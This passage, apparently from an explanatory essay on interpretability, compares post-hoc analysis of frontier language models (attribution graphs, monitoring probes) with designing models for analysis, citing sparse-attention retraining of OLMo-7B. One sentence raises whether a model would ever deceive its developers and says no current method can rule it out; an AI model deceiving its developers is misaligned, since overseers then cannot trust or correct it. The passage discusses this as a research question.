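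### A frontier language model

No fully interpretable model yet has frontier capability, so anyone who wants to understand the strongest models has to analyse them after training.

How well analysing afterwards works depends on the question. An attribution graph can suggest how a model completed an acronym, and experiments on the original model can test the suggestion. Developers can use a probe to monitor for a known kind of misuse if they have labelled examples of it. But a graph covers only one prompt, and its error nodes could hide the mechanism that matters. Whether the model would ever deceive its developers is a question about every input, like the one the pendulum's proof settles, and neither designing for analysis nor analysing afterwards can answer it today.

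Developers can also combine the two approaches in one model. Draye and colleagues made the attention in OLMo-7B sparse after ordinary training. Their two weeks of extra training would cost about \$1,000, at an assumed rental price of \$3 an hour for the chip. The slight rise in loss would affect every later use of the model. If tracing also becomes faster in larger models, as it did in GPT-2, a developer could accept slightly lower capability to make post-hoc analysis much easier, without requiring every part of the network to be readable.
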